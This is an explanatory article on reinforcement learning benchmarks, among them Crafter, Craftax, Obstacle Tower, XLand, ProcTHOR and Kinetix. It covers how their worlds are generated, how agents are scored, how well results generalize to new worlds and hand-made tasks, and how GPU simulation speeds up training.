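The score also reflects how quickly an agent learns. The second agent could score 50 by unlocking every achievement in half of its episodes throughout training, or by unlocking none in the first half of its episodes and all of them in each episode afterwards.

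### Results within a million steps

DreamerV2 scored highest of Hafner's agents in 2021, at 10.0. It learns a model of the game and trains inside it. PPO scored 4.6, and Rainbow, which estimates the value of each action, scored 4.3. A random policy scored 1.6. None of these agents collected iron.

Five human experts read the instructions and practiced for several hours, then scored 50.5 over 100 games. They unlocked all 22 achievements in five of those games. Finding a diamond and eating a homegrown plant were the hardest, with success rates of 12 and 8 percent.

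Scores under the standard budget have since risen but remain far below the human score. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) report 16.2 for an agent that predicts its own internal summary of the next image instead of the image itself. They list 14.5 for DreamerV3, DreamerV2's successor, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The highest score they cite is 19.4, from a 2023 method that changes which past experiences the agent replays.

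The score and the return can rank agents differently. PPO outscored Rainbow in 2021 but had a lower return, 4.2 compared with 5.0. Rainbow collected saplings in 97 percent of its episodes and ate cows more often, while PPO was better at making wood tools, which lead to harder achievements. In Hauri and Zenke's comparison, DreamerV3 has the lower score but the higher return, 11.7 compared with 9.8. Hafner acknowledges that because agents train to maximize reward, a score that weights achievements differently measures something they pursue only indirectly.

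Some recent papers change how many frames agents train on. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) compares agents after ten million frames, so its scores belong in a separate ranking. Other papers treat the game mainly as a convenient first check. *CrafterDojo* (2025) likens the game's role to that of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which researchers test image-recognition methods before moving to larger problems.

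### The same achievements after 100 billion steps

In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) argue that the million-step limit has made Crafter largely a test of how fast agents learn. They rewrote the game to run about 250 times faster on a graphics processor. Their version, Craftax-Classic, keeps the 22 achievements but caps the number of creatures and uses a slightly different noise function for the terrain. It can also represent the scene as symbols instead of an image. A PPO agent with memory earned about 90 percent of the maximum return after a billion steps.

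In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent without memory in Craftax-Classic for 100 billion steps. The table shows the percentage success rates for the chain of achievements that leads to a diamond and for eating a plant. DreamerV2's rates are calculated over all of its training episodes in the original Crafter, while PPO's are measured at the stated point in training.

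| Achievement | Human experts | DreamerV2, 1 million steps | PPO, 1 billion steps | PPO, 100 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 100 | 92.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Place table | 100 | 85.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Make wood pickaxe | 100 | 59.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Collect stone | 100 | 42.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Make stone pickaxe | 78 | 0.2 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Collect iron | 53 | 0 | 93.4 | 100 |
| Make iron pickaxe | 26 | 0 | 74.4 | 94.4 |
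| Collect diamond | 12 | 0 | 14.9 | 41.7 |
| Eat plant | 8 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 52.8 |

Crafter's formula gives about 92 when applied to all 22 of PPO's final success rates, well above the human score of 50.5. That comparison is little guide to how well each learns, because PPO trained for 100 billion steps. A person would need more than 600 years to play that many at five steps per second, the rate Matthews and colleagues managed when they played.

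The table also shows that PPO made an iron pickaxe in almost every episode by the end, but found a diamond in only 44 percent of those episodes. Human experts who had the pickaxe found a diamond 46 percent of the time. PPO's large lead in diamonds therefore comes from making the pickaxe far more reliably.

The final rates are less precise than they look. They are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests that each comes from only 36 episodes. By the same reasoning, the rates after 10 billion steps appear to come from 59 episodes. Between those two points, the success rate for collecting diamonds rose from 30.5 to 41.7 percent, which could easily be chance with so few episodes. The rate for eating plants rose from 20.3 to 52.8 percent, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance.

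A low success rate can mean either that the agent is unable to do something or that it has little reason to try. Naderi and colleagues ran the agent trained for 10 billion steps for 10,000 more episodes and found that 69 percent of them ended in lava. Falling into lava ends the episode without any loss of reward, whereas starving reduces the reward by 0.1 for each health point lost. Regaining a point doesn't fully offset the loss, because the algorithm shrinks later rewards by 1 percent per step. A point lost now and regained 100 steps later has a net value of about −0.06. Once the agent has collected most of the achievements, an early death can therefore be worth more than staying alive.

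Naderi and colleagues then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying. It stopped walking into lava and did significantly better at finding diamonds and eating plants. They trained only one agent with each reward, but the result suggests that the first agent's low rates came partly from the reward.

Discounting may also explain why agents learn to eat plants so late. A sapling can take hundreds of steps to ripen. With a discount of 1 percent per step, a reward of 1 that arrives in 500 steps is worth less than 0.01 when the agent plants the sapling, far less than the reward for a single health point.

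### Nine floors and 226 points

PPO came so close to solving Craftax-Classic that Matthews and colleagues also built a harder game, Craftax, with ideas from NetHack. The player descends through nine floors, including a dungeon, mines, sewers, and realms of fire and ice, to a final boss. Craftax has 19 kinds of creature and 43 actions, compared with three and 17 in Craftax-Classic. It shuffles the effects of its colored potions in every episode, so an agent must try them again and remember what each color does.

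The Craftax paper and website both state that Craftax has 65 achievements, but the paper lists 67. The rewards for all 67 add up to the stated maximum reward of 226.

| Class | Achievements | Reward for each | Total reward | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 25 | 1 | 25 | Collect wood, collect a diamond, eat a plant |
| Intermediate | 18 | 3 | 54 | Enter the dungeon, open a chest |
| Advanced | 15 | 5 | 75 | Enter the sewers, enchant a sword |
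| Very advanced | 9 | 8 | 72 | Enter the fire realm, defeat the necromancer |

Researchers usually report the return in Craftax as a percentage of the maximum, 226. All 22 of Crafter's achievements together are worth less than 10 percent of that. In Crafter's formula, an achievement counts as harder the less often the agent succeeds at it, while Craftax's designers decided each achievement's difficulty in advance. They first tried a reward of 1 for every achievement, but agents that entered the dungeon usually died quickly, so agents learned to stay out of it.

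Craftax has a quick test that allows a million steps and a main one that allows a billion. At release in 2024, PPO with memory did best on the main test. It mastered most of the basic achievements and some intermediate ones, and often entered the dungeon, but it almost never reached the mines on the next floor. None of the three methods that reward exploration improved on ordinary PPO, and one did significantly worse. Training PPO with memory for 10 billion steps barely helped.

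The success rates for individual achievements showed a change of strategy that would not have been visible in the return. As the agents improved, they defeated zombies less often, and PPO with memory defeated them least often. Zombies live only on the surface, and the stronger agents were leaving for the dungeon, where each achievement is worth more. PPO with memory also ignored the achievement for eating a plant, which takes a long time and earns only 1 point.

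Agents have since gone only slightly deeper. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reports that, as far as its authors know, no algorithm trained on Craftax has got beyond the first four floors. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), after a billion steps, the agent could collect nine pieces of wood 90 percent of the time, but a single sapphire or ruby only about 1 percent of the time.

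### What the list of achievements leaves out

An achievement profile covers only the behavior its designer chose to count. When Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, the agent dug shelters, built bridges across lakes and blocked arrows with stones. Crafter counts the first stone the agent places in each episode, but not what it builds with later ones.

Some achievements require little skill. A random policy unlocks "wake up" in 93.6 percent of episodes, more often than human experts (73 percent) or PPO after 100 billion steps (91.7 percent). It also plants a sapling in 44.6 percent of episodes. Researchers therefore need the random policy's success rates to interpret an agent's.

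The rewards also match the list of achievements almost exactly, so a profile shows which rewarded tasks an agent learned, but not whether it could use its skills for a task that never earned a reward. Hafner's second benchmark partly avoids this problem by withholding the reward during training, but the better of the two agents he tested scored only 2.1, compared with 1.6 for the random policy.

Neither game's standard test includes worlds from a different distribution than the training worlds. Of the methods that adjust the training levels, only Prioritized Level Replay did significantly better than training on random ones. Matthews and colleagues suspect that this limit of the tests partly explains why the others did not, because such methods tend to show their advantage on levels designed separately from training.

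One of these methods also showed how much success rates depend on the generator. It made new training worlds by swapping tiles in existing ones. Its agent found diamonds in more than 30 percent of episodes in the edited worlds but only 7 percent in ordinary ones. The edited worlds tended to have more resources near the player's starting point.

Researchers could test agents in worlds that differ from the training worlds without writing a new generator. EnvPool, software that runs many copies of a game in parallel, lets them change the map size, the day length and the number of creatures. If an agent trained in ordinary worlds still crafted tools on a larger map but stopped finding iron, for example, its achievement profile would suggest a problem with exploration.

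### Training in fixed worlds

Ferrao and Cunha (2025), in *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, trained agents in a single Crafter world before moving them to random ones. For the first million steps, the seed never changed and the agents earned no reward for achievements. They instead received a bonus for reaching rarely visited states and causing rare changes:

$$r_i(s) = \frac{1}{n(s) + n(c)}$$

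Here $n(s)$ counts visits to a state and $n(c)$ counts occurrences of a change. The researchers then froze the resulting policy and combined it with a new one, which trained on the ordinary reward for another million steps in random worlds. DreamerV3 consistently earned higher returns there than IMPALA, an algorithm that does not learn a model of the game.

Ferrao and Cunha consider this a sufficient test of generalization to new worlds, but the second stage gave the agents Crafter's entire standard training budget in random worlds. The agents' returns may reflect what they learned there more than what they had learned in the fixed world. A zero-shot test would avoid this. To isolate the effect of the single world, the experiment would also need agents that spent the first million steps in random worlds. The researchers also ran each algorithm only once.

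Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Practice Makes Fluent*, report results for familiar and new worlds separately. They first trained two small language models on demonstrations of Crafter, then let them practice for ten rounds. Each round had two games in fixed training worlds and one in a new world, and the models learned only from the first two. The practice taught them to give good answers with less computation. The table shows the average number of achievements per game over seven repetitions.

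| Model | Training worlds | New worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, demonstrations only | 10.81 | 7.19 |
| Smaller, with practice | 11.54 | 8.40 |
| Larger, demonstrations only | 12.61 | 9.97 |
| Larger, with practice | 12.69 | 11.31 |

Practice helped more in the new worlds than in the training worlds, so the models did not simply memorize the places where they practiced. The larger model scored 27.0 in new worlds by Crafter's formula. That is higher than the 19.4 that Hauri and Zenke cite, but the agents that scored 19.4 started without demonstrations or a pretrained language model.

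The gap between familiar and new worlds is harder to explain, because the models trained only on demonstrations already showed a gap. The demonstrations may have come from the training worlds, or the training worlds may have been easier. The original models, before any training on Crafter, averaged about two achievements or fewer in both kinds of world, too few to reveal a difference in difficulty. Testing a competent agent that had trained on neither set of worlds could show whether one set was easier.

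## Three-dimensional worlds and transfer to tasks made by people

Crafter and Craftax test agents only in worlds from the same generator used in training. Scenes and tasks made by people are a harder test because they don't have to follow the generator's rules. Several groups have run such tests in three-dimensional simulations, where the agent moves through rooms or landscapes and sees them through a camera.

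### Obstacle Tower

*Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) introduced a game in which the player climbs a tower of up to 100 floors. The player must find each floor's exit before time runs out, and can collect orbs that add time. Hitting an enemy or falling into a pit ends the episode. The agent sees a color image, the number of keys it holds and the time left. It earns 1 point per floor, and a denser version of the reward adds 0.1 for opening a door, solving a puzzle or picking up a key.

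The generator starts each floor as a graph of two connected rooms, the start and the exit. It then applies rewriting rules that insert more rooms, such as one with a key or a puzzle. It numbers each room by how many locked doors the player must open to get there. The generator lays this graph out on a grid and fills each room from a template, and may choose some of the objects at random. It also picks the lighting and one of five visual themes (Ancient, Moorish, Industrial, Modern and Future), which determine textures and object shapes.

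Juliani and colleagues define three tests. In the "no generalization" test, the agent trains and is tested on one fixed tower. In the "weak generalization" test, it trains on 100 seeds and is tested on five others, which is the limited-level protocol with a very small test set. The "strong generalization" test also holds out a theme, so agents train in Ancient and Moorish towers and are tested in Industrial ones.

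They trained PPO and Rainbow for 20 million steps on an early version with 25 floors. They used the denser reward because the agents had learned little without it. The table gives the average number of floors completed.

| Player | Fixed tower | New towers | New towers, new theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on one tower | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| PPO, trained on 100 towers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on one tower | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
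| Rainbow, trained on 100 towers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| People | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |

When Rainbow trained on a single tower, it completed seven floors there but only one in other towers, so it had mostly memorized the training tower. After training on 100 towers, it completed 1.4 fewer floors when the layouts were new, and a further 2.6 fewer when the visual theme was also new. Unfamiliar artwork therefore reduced performance more than unfamiliar layouts did, as in most of the Procgen games that Ko and Ok modified. PPO's losses after training on 100 towers were small, but they are little evidence of generalization because it completed only one floor even in the training towers.

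Locked doors first appear on floor five, and the agents trained on 100 towers never learned to deal with them. Juliani and colleagues suspect that the agents needed to remember which doors they had already tried. Because the agents failed at these doors, we can learn almost nothing from their scores about how they would have handled new layouts or artwork on higher floors.

The human results come from 15 Unity employees who practiced for five minutes. With familiar themes, they climbed higher in new towers than they had in practice (15.6 floors compared with 12.3). With the new theme, Industrial, they did worse than in practice (9.3 floors compared with 12.0). People already know what doors and keys are for, so the Industrial theme may be harder to play. The study did not train an agent on that theme, which would have shown how much of the loss came from difficulty.

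### Generated games in XLand

A new theme changes how Obstacle Tower looks but not its rules. DeepMind's XLand also generates the rules. To make a world, the program chooses a rectangular area and covers it with terrain tiles, including ramps, that must connect properly with their neighbors. It adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colors. Each player gets a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three seconds.

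Stooke and colleagues build each player's goal from about 200 basic relations between players, objects and floors. A goal consists of one or more options, and the player needs to satisfy every relation in at least one of them. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when relation $j$ of option $i$ holds in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, the reward at each step is

$$r(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$$

In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the other's is to avoid being seen. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the highest possible return is 900. The agent can see its own goal but not the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge from the scene whether it has succeeded.

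With three options of three relations each, there are more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games. A random sample of a few thousand could easily miss the rarer kinds, so Stooke and colleagues built their test set to cover a wide range. They took worlds from different stages of a process that had made terrain harder as an agent improved, and added worlds with features the process rarely produced, such as a single central island. They included equal numbers of games at different levels of competitiveness, which they define as the share of rewarding situations in which some players, but not all, earn a reward. They then combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven sets of other players, including one that does nothing and one that acts at random, to get 11,746 test tasks.

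The training program generated tasks in much the same way as the test tasks were generated, but rejected any that matched a test task. The main test therefore resembles a test on held-out seeds more than the variety of games suggests, although its designers deliberately spread the tasks out.

### Percentiles instead of an average

The best possible return differs enormously between XLand tasks, so a plain average would mostly reflect the tasks with high returns. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide an agent's return for each goal by the best return that any mixture of their trained agents achieves. They calculate both returns against the least favorable opponents in the pool. They then sort the normalized scores and report every percentile from 0 to 50.

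An agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at all 51 percentiles and higher at one or more. Suppose agent A scores 1 on 60 of 100 tasks and 0 on the rest, while agent B scores 0.55 on all of them. A has the higher average, 0.60, and the higher median. But A's 10th percentile is 0 and B's is 0.55, so neither agent counts as better. Leaving out the percentiles above 50 prevents an agent from making up for widespread failure with excellent scores on a few tasks.

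The final agent earned some reward in 95 percent of the test tasks. Its normalized score was 82 percent at the 10th percentile and 112 percent at the median. Scores can exceed 100 percent because they are divided by the best result among a fixed set of reference agents, and that result can be far below the best possible one.

Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks in which the agent never earned a reward and concluded that no human could solve them either. Some required the agent to make an uncooperative opponent hold an object. They therefore claim that the agent scores in every test task a person could solve. However, the agent counts as scoring in a task even if it is rewarded on only one of 900 steps. An earlier agent, trained to reach a reward at least once, did so in 91 percent of tasks but had a 10th-percentile score of only 23 percent.

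### XLand's hand-written tasks

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of which the training generator would very rarely or never produce. These tasks include capture the flag, hide and seek, and keeping a ball from rolling down a slope. The final agent's average return was 585. No return can exceed 900, so this is at least 65 percent of the best possible average.

This average has the weakness that the percentiles were meant to avoid, since about 27 perfect scores and 15 zeros would also produce 585. The agent's behavior in individual tasks is more informative. In the rolling-ball task, the agent earns a reward whenever the ball is neither touching the bottom floor nor being held. A less trained agent repeatedly lifted the ball and dropped it, collecting rewards while it fell. The final agent threw the ball up the slope and blocked its way down, often pinning it against a wall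 for the rest of the episode.

In another task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher level with no ramp, a situation that the training generator could not create. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper level, froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp or may just disturb its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do. One successful episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it would help to repeat the task without the slab, or with a slab already in a useful position.

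Some of the hand-written tasks lie outside the generator's range, but they use the same shapes, relations, gadgets and physics as the training tasks, and the team that trained the agent wrote them.

DeepMind did not release XLand. Outsiders can check the mathematics and watch the published videos, but they can't rerun the agent, recalculate the reference scores or add to the 42 existing tasks. Unity, by contrast, announced an open-source release of Obstacle Tower in August 2019, together with the winners of a public competition (cited in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, 2020). Researchers have since used open suites such as XLand-MiniGrid and Kinetix to train agents on generated tasks, but those results can't confirm what DeepMind's agent did.

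### How ProcTHOR builds a house

*ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) tested agents on existing benchmarks, several of which had published results for comparison. The paper's field, embodied AI, studies agents that move through and interact with a simulated physical world. At the time, the field's simulators each offered between 15 and about 1,000 scenes, because artists had to model every room or someone had to scan a real building.

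ProcTHOR generates furnished houses for AI2-THOR, a simulator from the Allen Institute for AI, in the following steps.

1. The generator picks one of 16 room plans, such as a bedroom, a bathroom, a kitchen and a living room. The plan groups the rooms and gives them relative sizes. If the bedroom has weight 3 and the bathroom has weight 2, the bedroom gets about 60 percent of the area they share.
2. It draws a rectangle that is larger for houses with more rooms, then cuts up to ten smaller rectangles out of the corners.
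3. It divides the outline into groups of rooms and then into single rooms, and adds doors according to the plan. Only a kitchen and a living room can be open to each other.
4. It chooses materials for the walls, floors and ceiling, and sets the lighting for one of three times of day.
5. It furnishes each room by choosing a free rectangle, usually the largest, and placing a suitable object or group of objects there, such as a table with chairs. It usually repeats this seven times per room.
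6. It adds windows, paintings and televisions to the walls, then puts small objects such as mugs on the furniture.
7. It uses a flood fill to find every point on a 25-centimeter grid that the agent can reach. If any room has fewer than five such points, it discards the house and makes another from the same plan.

The generator produced 10,000 training houses in one hour on a workstation with four graphics processors. Professional artists spent about 320 hours on ArchitecTHOR, a set of ten large houses reserved for validation and testing.

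### From 10 to 10,000 houses

Most of the tests use ObjectNav, a task in which the agent must find an object of a named type, such as a bed or an apple. The agent succeeds if it stops within a meter of one and has it in view. Deitke and colleagues trained agents on 10 to 10,000 generated houses and tested them on four sets of scenes from other sources. RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR are earlier sets of hand-built interiors, and HM3D consists of three-dimensional scans of real homes. The table gives the percentage of successful searches.

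| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | AI2-iTHOR | HM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 28.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 18.6 | 20.9 | 42.0 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 17.2 | 33.1 | 53.0 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 64.9 | 9.7 |

Every agent trained until it succeeded in 80 percent of its training episodes, so the differences in the table can't come from some agents learning their training houses better than others. They could partly come from the amount of training, if agents with more houses needed longer to reach 80 percent. In the CoinRun experiment, by contrast, all agents got the same amount of training but reached different training scores.

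On RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR, each tenfold increase in the number of training houses added 11 to 13 percentage points, with no sign of leveling off. Deitke and colleagues conclude that more houses improve performance, but the results in the other two columns are less regular. On the scanned homes, the agent trained on 10,000 houses did no better than the one trained on 100. Adding houses from the same generator covers the range of houses it can produce more thoroughly, which helps only if the target scenes lie within or near that range.

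### Zero-shot and fine-tuned results

For the main results, Deitke and colleagues trained agents for each task on ProcTHOR houses, using 423 million steps for ObjectNav. They tested these agents zero-shot on each benchmark, then fine-tuned them on the benchmark's training scenes if it had any. The next table compares their success rates with the strongest earlier or competing result the paper lists.

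| Benchmark | Other agent | ProcTHOR, zero-shot | ProcTHOR, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNav, RoboTHOR | 47.0% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| ObjectNav, AI2-iTHOR | 68.4% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| ObjectNav, ArchitecTHOR | 18.5% | 31.4% | No training scenes |
| ObjectNav, HM3D | 54.0% | 9.0% | 53.0% |
| Rearranging a room | 7.1% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Moving an object with a robot arm | 29.2% | 37.9% | No improvement |

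The RoboTHOR result is among the most persuasive. The ProcTHOR agent succeeded more often than the earlier agent, even though only the earlier agent had trained on RoboTHOR's own scenes. Both used essentially the same network design, so the training scenes probably explain much of the difference, though the amount of training may also have differed.

Such a result is stronger evidence of generalization than a high score on held-out ProcTHOR seeds. Those seeds also produce single-floor houses, so testing on them can't show, for example, that an agent is unable to use stairs. The results of agents trained on the benchmark's own scenes also give some idea of how hard the test is, while a new set of seeds has no such results for comparison.

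The zero-shot result on HM3D's scanned homes was poor, at 9.0 percent. Deitke and colleagues raised it to 13.2 percent with a larger network and sharper images, but they also adapted the training to HM3D by changing the training houses to match its larger homes and training only on its six types of object.

Fine-tuning on 80 scanned homes for about 220 million steps, as many as the agent had already spent in generated houses, raised the standard agent's success rate to 53 percent. The results do not include the same network trained only on the scans, so they don't show how much the generated houses contributed. The larger agent reached 54.4 percent, barely above the best competing entry, but took more direct routes.

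### What the training houses and the test scenes share

The benchmarks with good zero-shot results have a lot in common with the training houses. RoboTHOR, AI2-iTHOR and ArchitecTHOR all run in the same simulator family, and ObjectNav has the same rules in each. Most of ProcTHOR's objects come from AI2-THOR's library. Deitke and colleagues divided the models of common objects between training and testing, but models of types with five or fewer can appear in both, so an agent tested in a new house may be looking for an object it saw in training.

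The generator also draws on hand-made rooms more directly. To decide how often a mug should stand on a counter, the researchers counted such pairings in rooms from AI2-iTHOR or RoboTHOR, which also supply some of the test benchmarks. The paper doesn't state whether the count included test rooms. Even if it covered only training rooms, agents described as zero-shot had trained in houses where small objects were placed using the target's statistics. Training the same agent on houses generated with frequencies from another source would measure how much this helped.

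HM3D shares much less with ProcTHOR, and the zero-shot success rate on it was far lower. Its homes are also larger, so the simulator and the appearance of the scans may not explain the whole difference. In the room-rearrangement task, which uses the same simulator as ProcTHOR, the zero-shot agent still did only about half as well as one trained on the benchmark's own scenes.

Jestel and colleagues tested their navigation policies outside the simulator by running them on a real wheeled robot without retraining. The policy trained on all four map generators crossed a cluttered arena reliably but got stuck in dead ends in a maze-like layout, where a version with memory did better. The robot's laser readings differ much less between simulation and reality than camera images do, so this success is only weak evidence that an ObjectNav agent would work in a real house.

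### Worlds produced by learned models

A learned world model can replace the level generator, the physics engine and the artwork. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a world from a written prompt, drawing each frame in response to the player's actions. DeepMind used such worlds to test SIMA, its agent for following written instructions in three-dimensional games. In November 2025, the company reported that SIMA's successor, SIMA 2, could orient itself and follow instructions in worlds newly generated by Genie 3.

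These worlds don't reuse code or object libraries from ordinary games, so testing an agent trained only in those games avoids much of the overlap between training and testing found in ProcTHOR. But success is harder to measure in them. AI2-THOR records the position of every object, so a program can check whether the agent stopped within a meter of the bed. When a model produces only images, a person or another model has to judge the outcome. A failed search is also ambiguous, because the agent may have taken a wrong turn or the bed may have vanished while out of view.

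Repeating a test exactly would require access to the agent and the same prompt, model version and random numbers. Without these, outsiders can confirm from a video that an agent succeeded once, but they can't estimate how often it succeeds. To make that estimate possible, the developers would need to choose a list of prompts and goals before testing and report every result.

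## Training for billions of steps on graphics processors

The CoinRun experiment could not separate the effect of adding training levels from the effect of repeating each level less often. Separating them requires training more agents for much longer, and the speed of the environment limits how many steps a researcher can run. A billion steps take almost 28 hours at 10,000 steps per second and about 17 minutes at a million steps per second. An experiment with eight training sets and five repetitions of each needs 40 such runs, which would take 46 days at the lower speed and 11 hours at the higher.

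### Moving the simulator onto the graphics processor

Researchers have usually run the game on a computer's main processor and the neural network on a graphics processor, so observations and actions have to be copied between the two at every step. JAX, a Python library, lets the game run on the graphics processor too. The researcher writes a function that advances one game by one step, and JAX turns it into a function that advances thousands of games at once. It can then compile the games, the network and the learning algorithm into one program, so no data has to leave the graphics processor during training. Matthews and colleagues used this method to train an agent in Craftax-Classic for a billion steps in 51 minutes.

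*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) measured the gain in speed for a suite of two-dimensional physics tasks. It compared its JAX physics engine, Jax2D, with Box2D, an established engine that runs on the main processor. The table gives each engine's peak steps per second.

| | Box2D | Jax2D |
|---|---|---|
| Physics engine alone | 1,982,000 | 9,049,000 |
| Training an agent | 24,000 | 824,000 |

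On its own, Jax2D is less than five times as fast as Box2D, but training with it is 34 times as fast, so most of the gain comes from running everything on the graphics processor rather than from faster physics. The comparison is approximate because the engines were tested with different training software and Jax2D simulated a larger scene. Jax2D also needs many copies of the game to be fast. It was fastest with 16,384 copies, each advancing only about 550 steps per second, and Box2D was faster with fewer than 1,024 copies.

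These are best-case speeds. The main Kinetix agents used a more complex network and took 7 to 14 hours per billion steps, which is only 20,000 to 40,000 steps per second.

Truong and colleagues list several ways to speed up an environment without JAX, including CuLE, which runs thousands of Atari games on a graphics processor, and PufferLib, which can run Procgen. But JAX remains popular for rewriting older benchmarks. *JAXtari* (2026) rewrites Atari games in JAX and runs up to 8,192 copies at once.

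### The price of speed

Every copy of a JAX environment must carry out the same instructions on arrays of the same size, so some kinds of variation require extra computation. XLand-MiniGrid, a JAX suite of gridworlds, offers layouts with one, two, four, six or nine rooms. If the layout could differ between copies, the program would have to build every layout for each copy and discard all but one. The experimenter therefore chooses one layout before training (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023). The objects move between episodes but the walls do not, so the agent never encounters a new floor plan during training.

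Kinetix has a similar inefficiency. An ordinary physics engine can skip pairs of shapes that are far apart, but Jax2D calculates a possible collision for every pair at every step. A large Kinetix scene has up to 16 shapes, including the floor, ceiling and walls, which makes up to 120 pairs. Most of these calculations have no effect because the shapes aren't touching.

Designers often keep their worlds simple to reduce this computation. *JAXenstein* (2026) recreates simplified first-person tasks from older benchmarks, but its worlds do not yet have other characters or movable objects. Giving the agent images instead of symbols also slows training, in XLand-MiniGrid from about a million steps per second to about 20,000.

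### Rules and goals in XLand-MiniGrid

XLand-MiniGrid uses MiniGrid's simple rooms and, like the original XLand, generates the task as well as the world. A goal is a condition the agent must bring about, such as having two objects side by side. A rule replaces objects with new ones when a condition holds. A ruleset consists of a goal, any number of rules and the starting objects.

In one sample task, the agent must place a red circle next to a green circle, but the grid starts with no red circle. One rule turns a blue pyramid and a purple square into a red circle when they are side by side. The agent must therefore carry the pyramid to the square, then carry the new red circle to the green one. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, it can no longer solve the task in that trial.

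In the main experiments, the agent sees neither the goal nor the rules. It gets repeated trials of the same task, with the objects in new positions each time, and has to work out what to do from its successes and failures. Its memory carries over between trials, but its network does not change.

Nikulin and colleagues generate each task backward from the goal. They pick a goal, then rules that produce the objects it needs, then rules that produce the objects those rules need. In the most complex benchmark, which goes back three stages, a goal with two objects can require $2 + 4 + 8 = 14$ rules. Up to four misleading rules can bring the total to 18. Each object appears only once, so triggering a misleading rule can ruin the trial.

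This procedure has too many branches to run efficiently in JAX, so the researchers generated the tasks in advance. They released four benchmarks, called trivial, small, medium and high, each with a million different rulesets, and versions of medium and high with three million.

A million rulesets can contain far fewer different problems. Tasks in the trivial benchmark have no rules, only a goal and some irrelevant objects. For one experiment, Nikulin and colleagues kept about 300,000 training tasks with three types of goal: hold an object, stand next to an object, or put two objects side by side. Seven shapes in ten colors make at most 70 objects and 2,415 pairs, so these tasks contain at most $70 + 70 + 2{,}415 = 2{,}555$ different goals. On average, each goal must appear in more than 100 tasks that differ only in the irrelevant objects.

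### A trillion steps and three kinds of goal

Nikulin and colleagues trained agents for 10 billion steps with RL², the method with a lasting memory that Packer and colleagues had also tested. Training took three to five hours on one graphics processor. They gave each agent 25 trials on each of 4,096 tasks and reported the average return and the 20th percentile, the return that the agent matches or exceeds on 80 percent of the tasks. Performance was far from optimal, especially at the 20th percentile.

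They trained agents on the high benchmark for a trillion steps, which took 72 hours on eight graphics processors. If an agent spent the listed 12,800 steps on each task, it met each of the million rulesets about 78 times on average. The extra training did not significantly improve the agents' performance, so a shortage of steps or rulesets probably doesn't explain the low score. The learning algorithm or the network could be responsible.

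In the generalization experiment, agents trained on the three types of goal described above and were tested on all the others, which included placing one object directly above another or to its left. A large gap between training and test performance remained on all four benchmarks, even the trivial one. Some of this gap may exist because the test goals are harder. An agent that puts two objects side by side at random satisfies "directly above" only about a quarter of the time. Training another agent on every type of goal and testing it on the same tasks would show how much of the gap comes from difficulty.

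Some of the difficulty remains even when the agent can see the goal and rules. In another experiment, an agent with this information trained on 65,536 medium tasks and was tested on 1,024 new ones. It solved simple rulesets suboptimally, but its 20th-percentile score was close to zero.

### Physics puzzles in Kinetix

Kinetix varies the agent's body as well as its task. A level consists of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the agent controls all the motors and thrusters. It must make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The agent earns 1 point for success and loses 1 for touching red, with a small additional reward for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together. The same rules can produce a walking robot, a pinball table or a catapult, depending on how the pieces fit together.

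The generator starts with an empty scene and adds shapes one at a time, either loose or attached to an existing shape. It ensures that each level has one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster, and it discards any level that an agent would solve by doing nothing. It can't identify which of the remaining levels are impossible, so the training method concentrates on levels that the agent solves about half the time.

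Matthews, Beukman and colleagues also designed 74 levels by hand and kept them for testing. Some are versions of standard tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or balancing a pole, and others are new. Unlike some of XLand's hand-written tasks, all of them could in principle be produced by the generator, so the test does not require an agent to go beyond the generator's range. It measures whether the agent can handle levels that people find interesting, which may be very rare in the generator's output.

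The researchers trained agents for 5 billion steps on generated levels of three sizes, then tested them without further training on the hand-designed levels of the same size.

| Size | Most polygons, including four boundaries | Most circles | Most joints | Most thrusters | Result on hand-designed levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Solved most |
| Medium | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Solved some |
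| Large | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 | Improved slowly and unevenly |

The weak result on large levels has several possible causes. The hand-designed levels are harder, and Matthews and colleagues suspect that more of the generated ones are impossible, which would leave fewer levels to learn from. An agent trained on randomly chosen large levels did worse on the test than a random policy, so the choice of training levels also mattered. A single longer run on large levels kept improving, which suggests that 5 billion steps were too few.

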